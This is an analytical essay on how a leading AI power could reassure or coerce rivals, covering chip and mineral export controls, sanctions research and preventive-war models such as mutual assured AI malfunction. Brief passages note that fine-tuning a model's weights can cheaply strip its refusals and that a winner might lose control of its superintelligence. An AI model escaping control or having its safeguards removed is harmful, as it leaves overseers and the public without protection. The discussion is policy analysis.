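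Libya and Ukraine both gave up potential means of enforcing the promises they received. A state that yielded to an AI leader would have a further problem, because the leader might be much stronger by the time it had to keep its promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage.

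They describe two difficulties. In the power shift problem, a penalty that would deter the United States today might mean little to it after AI had multiplied its wealth and weapons. The type shift problem arises because governments change. A restrained president may have an aggressive successor, or may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Libya's experience resembles the second problem, since a different president helped overthrow Qaddafi for reasons neither side had foreseen in 2003.

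In Patell and Guest's formal models, a penalty for breaking a promise of restraint works only if it is at least as large as what an aggressive leader would gain from domination. Making a sacrifice in advance doesn't help, because an aggressive state would make the same sacrifice. It has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it is strong enough to dominate them.

A model of preventive war shows how much doubt a rival can tolerate about a leader's restraint. Let *q* be the chance that a restrained leader later turns aggressive, *L* what the rival would then lose, and *w* what it would lose by fighting now. The rival prefers to trust the leader only if *q* × *L* is no greater than *w*. If subjugation would be ten times as bad as fighting now, the rival would not trust a leader with more than a 10 per cent chance of turning aggressive. A rival deciding whether to surrender its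 own AI programme would have to make a similar calculation.

How serious these problems are depends on how strong the leader becomes. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that nobody could enforce an earlier promise against a state with a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks it more likely than not that a state which alone developed superintelligence would gain such an advantage. A reader who had also studied the question put the chance below 10 per cent in reply, because a rival's nuclear forces would be so hard to eliminate. If the reader is right, other states could still punish a broken promise, and the leader's assurances would be about as believable as those of a strong state today.

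Patell and Guest note that uncertainty also makes reassurance easier. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would abuse one. If the rival gives the first a 50 per cent chance, and each of the others a 50 per cent chance given those before it, its estimated chance of subjugation is 12.5 per cent. Reassurance that lowered the chance of abuse to 30 per cent would reduce this to 7.5 per cent, below the 10 per cent limit in the previous example. The promise of restraint might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

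If the rival halted its AI programme as the leader demanded, it could no longer catch up, which would make an American advantage more likely. If that probability rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the total would be 13.5 per cent even after the reassurance. A promise that is enough to prevent an attack could therefore fail to persuade the rival to halt.

### How a leader could limit itself

Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough but that several together might be. The measures differ in who could check them and who could undo them.

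| Measure | Who could verify it | Who could reverse it | Would it survive overwhelming power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Rivals, only by comparing words with conduct | The president or a successor | Only if the leader's intentions stayed the same |
| Respect for sovereignty in models' rules | Anyone could read the rule; inspectors would have to test whether models obeyed it | The developer, or a government that obtained the model | Only if every powerful model and its successors kept the rule |
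| Hardware limits | Inspectors with access to chips and data centres | The government, by tampering with chips or building others | For as long as replacing the chips took |
| Institutional limits | Congress and the courts; rivals would see only the public part | Congress, or a president who found a way round the law | Only while the president still had to obey domestic institutions |

Private assurances require no sacrifice, so an aggressive leader would offer them too. Regular meetings could still help with the type shift problem by giving a rival repeated chances to notice changes in the leader's aims. The leader could also use the meetings to learn whether its other assurances were working.

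AI companies publish specifications that describe how their models should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule to respect national sovereignty, which the United States has already pledged to do in the UN Charter. If the rule worked perfectly, models would refuse to help attack another state even when the government told them to. Current models don't follow their rules that reliably. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can also remove its refusals cheaply with further training. A rival would have to be sure that no secret model lacked the rule, and that no obedient model was helping to build a successor without it. A rule that nobody could remove would solve some of these problems but stop developers from correcting a dangerous mistake.

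Hardware limits, which use devices to control what AI chips can be used for, might prevent a model from acquiring certain dangerous abilities, but the technology could take several years to develop. A more basic difficulty is that a model with no obvious military skills could still do research that led to new weapons. Blocking all such research would sacrifice much of advanced AI's value, so a leader would be reluctant to accept it.

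Institutional limits would make it harder for a few officials to use AI against another country on their own. The United States could appoint people with a record of restraint, restrict who may use models without the sovereignty rule, and tell Congress more about secret weapons programmes. The defense secretary can now leave some of these programmes out of the usual reports and brief only a handful of legislators and staff. Congress could also insist on being consulted before any first strike.

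The law would need careful wording. Presidents must normally end military action within 60 days if Congress hasn't authorised it, but in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities". A bill proposed in 2014 would have required consultation before significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A quick attack by autonomous weapons could fail to meet either condition. New rules might also alarm a rival, because special limits on AI weapons could suggest that the United States was about to have them.

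Patell and Guest also consider more speculative measures that would take some control away from the leader. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The host might not be able to defend the chips against a much stronger United States, but it could destroy them as soon as the United States attacked the rival. The leader could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, though it would have to prove that it had no large arsenal of ordinary ones.

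A third idea is an automatic penalty, such as a device that cuts power to military data centres if the United States strikes first. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This provision was aimed at Iran, the weaker side, and did not stop the United States from leaving the deal in 2018.

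These measures are more likely to survive a large shift in power because they don't depend entirely on the leader's continued goodwill. For the same reason, Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

### Side payments and shared benefits

A leader can also make yielding more attractive by offering something in return. In the example at the start, where the target would give up anything worth less than 60, a payment worth 20, made in advance, would raise that limit to 80. If the payment were only promised, and the target thought it had an even chance of arriving, the limit would rise only to 70.

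AI could make such payments very large. Delaney thinks a believable commitment to share the wealth from superintelligence would appeal strongly to states whose alternative was to risk nuclear war. But the value of this offer, like that of Amodei's promise of shared benefits, depends on what the leader does after its rival has yielded. The Libyan officials' disappointment shows that a target can feel cheated even when the coercer lifts most of its sanctions, if the two sides expected different rewards.

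What the leader offers in return affects how far the target has to trust it. The leader could easily cut off online access to its AI models, and the target would become more vulnerable as it came to depend on them. Money, medicines or power stations would be safer for the target once they had arrived. AI chips would be even more valuable to the target because they would help it resist later demands, but they would also reduce the lead that the leader was trying to protect.

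The two sides could exchange concessions and payments in stages, as Libya and its opponents did when they settled the Lockerbie dispute separately. This limits how much either side can lose at any one stage if the other breaks its word. It works less well if the leader's advantage keeps growing, because the leader would owe the last payments when it had least to fear from withholding them.

Growth would also make those payments easier to afford. If the leader's economy grew tenfold, a fixed annual payment would take a tenth of its former share of national income, so even a leader with little goodwill towards its former rival might keep paying. But if the leader later wanted something else from the rival, it could threaten to stop paying.

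## What the present lead in chips and models has bought

So far the United States has used its AI lead for political ends mainly by deciding who may buy American chips and use American models. It can withhold access to slow a rival down whatever the rival does (denial), which is closer to brute force than to coercion, or it can make access depend on a concession (compellence). These aims conflict, because a government can't bargain with chips it never intends to sell, and selling them gives up the delay.

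### How a chokepoint produces leverage

Farrell and Newman (2019) call the use of economic networks for coercion "weaponized interdependence". Money, data and goods tend to pass through a few highly connected hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect), provided its domestic institutions let it give orders to the companies running the hub. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies can do both. On the internet, the United States can collect information, but Farrell and Newman argue that it lacks the institutions to cut other states out.

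Advanced AI chips depend on several such hubs. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. American export law reaches foreign companies that use American technology, but Washington still needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their own makers of chipmaking equipment. The companies also have their own interests, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months for permission to sell to China.

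A chokepoint loses its value once the target finds a substitute, and using it gives the target a reason to look for one. Drezner (2020) points out in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that substitutes are harder to find for technologies that need enormous fixed investment. Chipmaking is one of these. He warns with the example of China, which withheld rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, from Japan during a dispute in 2010. China seemed to get its way, but its leverage weakened in the long term because Japan financed an Australian producer and reduced China's share of Japan's supply from about 90 per cent to about 60.

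A hypothetical example illustrates what a leader can get in return for access to its chips. Suppose the chips are worth 10 a year to a target that needs five years to develop its own. If the target trusts the leader to keep selling, it will concede anything worth less than 50. If it expects another ban after two years, the limit falls to 20. If buying foreign chips would also set back its own chip industry, at a loss of 15, the limit falls further, to 5.

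### The moves since October 2022

The American controls were first meant to deny China advanced chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in such chips. The rules that followed in October offered China no way to have them lifted. Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, but Washington banned those a year later. Nvidia then replaced them with the H20, which was much weaker at training models but good at running them.

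| Date | Move | Main purpose | What it asked of the other side | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023 | US bans sales of the best AI chips and the tools to make them | Denial | Nothing | China required export licences for gallium and germanium from August 2023 |
| December 2024 | US widens its chip controls; China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Denial, then retaliation | No stated demand | China suspended its ban in November 2025 and later extended the pause |
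| April 2025 | China requires export licences for seven rare earths | Compellence | Withdrawal of new US tariffs | Both sides cut tariffs sharply in May |
| April to July 2025 | US stops H20 sales, then agrees to allow them | Denial, then a bargaining concession | Renewed supply of rare-earth magnets | China approved more magnet exports |
| October 2025 | China widens its rare-earth controls | Compellence | Withdrawal of new US export restrictions | Both sides suspended their newest measures for a year |
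| December 2025 | US agrees to allow sales of the H200 | Commercial gain | No public demand of Beijing | Beijing admitted few of the chips |
| November 2026 | US restricts Chinese use of chips in other countries | Denial | Nothing of China; stricter enforcement by third countries | China threatened countermeasures |

Beijing presented its controls as national security measures and rarely attached a written demand. The Chinese demands in the table are therefore inferences from Beijing's complaints and from what it received when it relaxed the controls.

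### What Washington obtained for its chips

The H20 is the clearest case of the United States exchanging chips for something. In July 2025, when the Trump administration promised to license the chip, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that this was part of the agreement on magnets. But China had only begun restricting those magnets in April, so the United States was using chips to recover a supply it had recently lost. The exchange is therefore better evidence of Chinese leverage than of American leverage.

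The H200, a considerably stronger chip, brought no visible political concession. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the American rule of January 2026 limited shipments to China to half the quantity sold to American customers. Laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and Washington collected a 25 per cent tariff on them. These conditions protected American supply, security and revenue, but none required the Chinese government to change a policy.

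Beijing then kept most of the chips out by restricting imports, to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips that month without explaining why. In the preceding quarter, it had sold $2.4 billion worth of this generation of chips to Chinese customers.

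A government that expects another ban has good reason to refuse chips that would weaken its own industry, as in the example where the target would concede only 5. Beijing may also have been holding out for a better offer, since Washington still banned sales of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Either way, an offer of access gives leverage only to the extent that the target values it, and American officials seem to have valued the H200 more than Beijing did.

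### Whether denial has worked

Denial doesn't need Beijing's agreement, so its success depends on how far it has slowed China. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, the historian Chris Miller argues that it has slowed China, and calls privileged access to chips an important reason why American companies lead. He also says Chinese companies made up part of the shortfall by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. Rented chips now provide about a fifth of Chinese technology companies' AI computing power, and he writes that the share could reach a third in 2027.

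In The Cipher Brief, a contributor argues the opposite, that the controls are losing their effect. The contributor says the gap between the best American and Chinese models, once put at more than a year, has shrunk to two or three months despite the restrictions. That estimate is at the low end, and it can't settle the argument, because nobody knows how close China would have come with unlimited chips.

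Smuggling makes the effect of the controls even harder to measure. According to Engadget's *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*, a congressman reported that Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had been diverted to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting that they were trained on Blackwell chips. If they were, the controls failed to keep those chips from Chinese developers, but the quality of the models is weaker evidence that China can do without American hardware.

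The November 2026 rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced computing power. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count together towards this limit. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that the rented chips mattered.

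Miller mentions that some analysts had wanted to let China keep renting chips, because a China that depended on rented chips would have something to lose. An American government can cut off a remote customer in a day, but it can't recover a chip that has been sold. The new rule gave up much of this possible leverage in order to deny China the use of the chips. In Schelling's terms this was hardly coercion of China, because the rule named nothing that China could do to have the restriction removed. China's foreign ministry nevertheless called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

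### How China used its minerals

China is behind the United States in AI but has the better claim to have coerced the other. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also refines most of the world's rare earths. Chips, satellites and weapons all need some of these materials.

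When President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, China responded with its own tariffs and required export licences for seven rare earths. Manufacturers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week in May. That month the two governments agreed to reduce the new American tariffs on China from 145 per cent to 30, and China's from 125 to 10. The Straits Times article credits the mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down. Washington was also under pressure because the tariffs were alarming investors and threatening American importers with shortages.

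The second round that autumn is a clearer test. On 29 September Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China said it would require export licences for more rare earths and for some foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. When he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month, Washington agreed to suspend its ownership rule for a year and halve a tariff linked to fentanyl. China agreed to suspend the October controls and buy American soybeans.

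Each side had therefore given up a measure it had only just introduced, which looks more like an exchange than a surrender. But the American rule had been in force and the Chinese controls mostly had not, so China gained real relief by holding back a threat. China also kept much of its leverage. The licences of April 2025 stayed in force, and Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that a ban on sales to American military users did too.

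Beijing has relaxed its other controls only for short periods, so it can still threaten to reimpose them. In November 2026 it extended the pause in its gallium, germanium and antimony ban by two months, to 27 January 2027, a date shortly after the trade truce is due to expire.

American requests for more have had little success. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) lists three American requests, which were larger purchases of farm goods, looser controls on rare earths and the release of two detained Americans. After the third meeting, China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised but only a fraction of the other farm goods. Rare-earth shipments were far below their earlier level, and neither detainee had been freed.

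China's success has limits too. Its minerals have helped it reverse new tariffs and restrictions, but they haven't ended the 2022 chip controls, which many American officials consider vital to national security. They also didn't prevent the new rule on rented chips. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry threatening countermeasures if Washington persisted. A week later, the ministry extended the pause in the minerals ban.

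The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing had to hold back because new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce. At the end of November it took the milder step of requiring export licences for certain advanced robots. Most finished two-legged humanoids appear to be exempt, according to AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots*.

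China's restrictions on mineral exports also encourage importers to find other sources. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the rare-earth company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that the US government, in a November 2026 advisory, accused Beijing of trying to prevent companies from diversifying their supplies. Japan's experience suggests that diversification works slowly. Every importer had warning in 2010, when China cut off supplies to Japan, but fifteen years later the same materials still gave China leverage over the much larger US economy.

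### Leverage over partners and third countries

The United States has obtained more from friendly states that want its chips. The best example is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Under American pressure, G42 said in 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware, and it sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a plan for a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.

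These concessions were real but limited. G42 changed its suppliers and investments, but the Emirates kept trading extensively with China. The Emirates also received much in return, so reward explains the agreement as much as pressure does.

The Biden administration tried to set access rules for almost every country with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which let close allies buy freely and limited how many advanced chips most other states could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. It replaced the rule with a licence requirement for most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a high risk of diversion to China. The Commerce Department also said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerated evasion. This threat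 is a form of compellence, because those governments can avoid the penalty by policing their own data centres, but it is too recent to judge.

Models offer similar leverage, although companies have so far made most of the decisions about access. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership in 2025. Neither demanded anything of Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that AI companies could also cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A government that wanted to do the same for its own ends would first need authority over the companies. Washington's falling-out with Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, shows that a government can't count on their cooperation.

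Chinese open-weight models limit what threats to cut off access to American systems can achieve, since a state that loses access can download a replacement. The replacement would be a few months behind, which is tolerable for most uses. The lag would matter more in cyber defence, where an attacker with the newer model may find weaknesses the defender can't. If companies kept their strongest systems for a few trusted customers, access to them would become more valuable.

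### The record of economic sanctions

It would not surprise scholars of sanctions that the United States succeeded with the Emirates and failed with China. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg, contains the best-known dataset, which covers 204 cases since the First World War. The researchers scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success.

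| Goal of the sanctions | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military potential | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

Small demands succeeded most often, as bargaining theory would suggest when the target has little at stake. Attempts to weaken a target's military potential, the closest match to the chip controls, did no better than attempts to change a regime.

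Robert Pape thought that even a success rate of a third was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the second edition and accepted only five, about 4 per cent of all cases. He attributed 18 of the others to the use of force, found no concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes rather than sanctions, and considered three too unclear to judge.

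Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape had asked whether sanctions could replace force, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contributed to the outcome, sometimes alongside force. Pape's count suggests that withholding chips alone would rarely make a state give up something important, but Elliott's objection allows that withholding them could strengthen other kinds of pressure. Neither count includes targets that gave in before anyone imposed sanctions.

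Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that states impose sanctions most readily on adversaries but obtain larger concessions from allies. An adversary fears that conceding will lead to further demands, as Finland did in 1939, while an ally has less reason to. In 1976 the United States got South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium by threatening its nuclear financing and the alliance. North Korea, which had no such relationship to lose, froze its plutonium programme in 1994 only in return for oil and the promise of new reactors.

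By this reasoning, China should be among the hardest targets for a chip embargo and the Emirates among the easiest, and the results so far fit that prediction. But these are only two cases, and Washington asked much less of the Emirates than it would have to ask of China in an agreement to limit AI.

### What might change with a much larger lead

The struggle over chips is more direct evidence about the effects of dependence than about the effects of superior AI. American leverage came from selling hardware that Chinese companies wanted, and China's came from selling materials that American factories needed. A state with far better AI than its rival could still have little to withhold if the rival bought nothing from it.

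A much larger lead could make access far more valuable. At present a Chinese company without the best chips can use domestic or smuggled ones and remain some months behind. If the leader's AI produced medicines or industrial designs that nobody else could match, the benefit in the earlier example might rise from 10 a year to 100, and a substitute might take 20 years to develop. Even a target that expected to lose access after two years would then make concessions worth up to 200. The present record can't rule this out, because Washington has never offered Beijing anything so valuable.

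The leader would also have stronger reasons to keep such things to itself, because the offers a rival wanted most would also do the most to help it catch up, as is true of AI chips today. Finished products such as medicines would help a rival catch up less, although it could stockpile or copy some of them.

Superior AI would not immediately end the leader's dependence on China's minerals either. It might design magnets without rare earths or cheaper ways to refine gallium, but someone would still have to build the mines and plants. Until they were built, a leader rapidly expanding its production of chips, robots and weapons would need more of these materials than the United States does now, so a Chinese refusal to sell them would do more damage.

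## What rivals may do before the lead matures

A growing AI lead brings few political benefits at first, and a rival that expects the lead to become much larger can act early. The rival can sabotage the leading AI project, go to war, speed up its own research or propose that both sides slow down. The leader therefore has to get through a period when the rival already has strong reasons to resist and the leader can't yet overcome that resistance.

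### When a shift in power leads to war

Political scientists disagree about which shifts in power are dangerous. According to A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, from *World Politics* (1958), war becomes likely when a state that dislikes the international order has nearly caught up with the leading state that shaped it. While the leading state is far ahead, weaker states can't challenge that order, and peace usually holds. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980) on rivalries between leading powers since the 1860s. They found that wars occurred only when one side was overtaking the other, and in only about half of those cases.

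James Fearon, and later Robert Powell in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), attribute preventive wars to the size and speed of a shift in power, wherever the shift begins. In their account, a commitment problem leads the declining state to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

Organski's power transition theory predicts less danger if the United States pulls far ahead in AI, because no rival could then challenge it. Fearon and Powell's account predicts more, because China's relative power would be falling quickly. Organski thought that states rose mainly through industrialisation, which took decades, so his theory is a weaker guide to a lead that might grow within months.

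### How fast and how large the shift must be

In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states divide a good in every period, for example every year, and the winner of a war keeps all of it from then on. Let *p* be the rising side's chance of winning a war now and *q* its chance from the next period onwards. Here *d* is the weight that governments give to the next period compared with this one, and *k* is the declining side's cost of war, measured in periods' worth of the good. Even if the rising side gives up the whole good for one period, the declining side prefers war if

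*d* × *q* − *p* > (1 − *d*)² × *k*.

The cost of war matters little in this formula when *d* is close to 1, because a war happens once but its winner keeps the good forever. A declining side that stays at peace doesn't fully escape the cost either, because the rising side can later threaten war to extract concessions worth as much.

Suppose *d* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.5. If *q* is 0.9, the left side is 0.31 and (1 − *d*)² is 0.01, so peace holds only if war would cost the declining side more than 31 periods' worth of the good. If *q* is 0.55, the left side is slightly negative, and the declining side has no motive to fight even if war costs it nothing.

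The figure of 31 is too high for most real disputes because the formula doesn't limit what the rising side can demand. With *k* at 31, the rising side would later demand four times the whole good in every period. If it can take no more than the whole good, the declining side can get at most one period of the good through peace, and nothing afterwards. War gives the declining side an even chance of holding the good for ever. Holding it for ever is worth 10 periods of the good, so war is worth 5 minus *k*. Any war cost above 4 therefore keeps the peace.

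The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the rising side's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight steps of 0.05, the declining side has no motive to fight at any step, provided the rising side makes concessions, which may have to be large. With a war cost of 2, a declining side that expects no shift would accept 30 per cent of the good. If it expects the first step of 0.05, it will fight unless it gets 75 per cent until then. An AI lead that everyone expects to grow could therefore weaken the leader's bargaining position at first.

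When the model is applied to AI, the outcome depends heavily on how much strength changes before the two governments can renegotiate. Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion resembles the jump from 0.5 to 0.9. If armed forces and factories took years to use better AI, the change would look more like a series of small steps.

All-out war between nuclear powers would probably do each side more harm than almost any gain could offset, so in the model peace holds if war is the rival's only alternative. Sabotage might bring the rival much smaller losses. In the example with the sudden jump, sabotage that stopped the shift permanently would save the rival 0.4 of the good in every later period, a total worth 3.6 periods of the whole good. Sabotage that delayed the shift by one period would save only 0.36 of a period's worth. A rival that expected only a short delay would therefore accept much less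 risk of retaliation, though it could attack again later.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains the leading AI powers. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival has a reason to stop a state from building superintelligence whether or not the state could control it, because the rival's survival would depend on the state's goodwill if it kept control, and everyone would be in danger if it didn't.

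Rivals could begin with spying and move on to more severe attacks. Insiders or hackers might secretly damage a model during training, so that it performed poorly for no obvious reason. Open cyberattacks could disable the cooling of a data centre or the power stations that supply it. If these failed, a state might fire missiles at data centres or threaten other targets.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a leader could protect itself by building underground. Construction would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened. They want states to make the threat of sabotage safer by building data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and explaining in advance how they would escalate. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services.

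Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would let the weaker side coerce the stronger one by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence, but several companies already say they are trying to build superintelligence, so demanding that they stop would be compellence, which means forcing someone to change what they are already doing. The leader would also need assurance that its rival wouldn't use the pause to overtake it. Delaney expects the United States to retaliate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself. Russia may have even more reason than China to use sabotage, because it has little chance of competing in AI.

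The historical examples Hendrycks and colleagues give are weaker than their theory. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. The Stuxnet operation damaged Iran's enrichment plant, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

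### Objections to MAIM and the replies

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Yet each side would feel pressure to strike early on uncertain evidence, because a rival that had already reached superintelligence could block the attack. In an earlier commentary that raised some of these objections, Mazarr and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

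Mazarr also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after being attacked, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM requires a state to strike first, before its rival's project is complete. The threat can still deter if the leading state believes it, but the two sides lack the superpowers' security against a surprise attack.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to the critics, and Delaney draws on their reply in his survey of the debate. One common objection is that nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable. The United States could gradually add chips and enlarge its training runs without giving China an obvious moment to act. Delaney answers that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably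 be bolder if it knew NATO would never fire. China could also make its limits clearer by starting with small acts of sabotage and leaving time to negotiate.

These answers are more convincing for cyberattacks than for missiles. States already carry out cyberattacks on each other without going to war. But a leader may not notice covert sabotage, or may mistake it for a technical fault, and so have no reason to change its policy. Open attacks send a clearer message but are more likely to escalate.

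Delaney suggests that sabotage might work because AI computing is still concentrated in relatively few places. Even if a leader could defend its data centres, doing so would take time and might let China catch up. China could also claim to have hidden malicious code in American models, which might make the US military reluctant to use them. The threat of sabotage would be much weaker if the leader spread its training over many sites or moved it underground.

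Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall et al. think governments would be most likely to take such a risk again if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A race could also increase the chance of war in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

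### How likely is successful sabotage?

Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives each a rough probability.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | One reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | About 70% | Many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence |
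| If so, Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China fears escalation and may expect to catch up anyway |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | The United States may think China is bluffing |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. They also imply a 17 per cent chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States doesn't back down.

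Delaney describes the claims as largely independent, but the calculation doesn't require independence if each estimate already assumes the earlier claims are true, as his wording suggests. However, China's decision to attack depends on how it expects the United States to respond, as Delaney notes, and this complicates the calculation.

Suppose, for example, that before any attack there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. China can partly tell whether it would, so China's chance of attacking is 80 per cent if the United States would back down and 30 per cent if it wouldn't. China's overall chance of attacking is still 60 per cent, but the chance that it attacks and the United States backs down is 48 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if the two were independent. Multiplying by Delaney's 70 per cent for the first claim gives a final figure of about 34 per cent,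 compared with 25 per cent under independence.

The dependence could also work the other way. If China attacked mainly when it was desperate, it might do so much damage that the American public demanded revenge. If we knew only that the second and third claims each had a 60 per cent chance given the first, the final figure could be anywhere from 14 to 42 per cent.

A more basic problem with using the 25 per cent figure to measure deterrence is that it estimates only successful sabotage and leaves out cases in which the threat alone is enough. If the threat worked perfectly, the United States would never race and China would never attack. Delaney's second claim would then be false, even though MAIM had succeeded.

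### Whether each side would prefer to slow down

A rival that doesn't attack the leader can race instead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But a government that knows this has good reason to attack a rival's project. The United States could avoid an attack only if its adversaries didn't understand the stakes, if it kept the project secret, or if its adversaries thought they could win the race themselves. The first possibility removes the main reason to race, and the last requires a close race with little time for safety.

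If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the lead may never become decisive. If it can't steal the research, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that a winner might lose control of its superintelligence, or that the few people in charge of it might overthrow democracy at home.

They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint too. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Each state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 9, that threshold would rise to 50 per cent. If it were worth more than 10, the states would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the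 other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race in which both take part.

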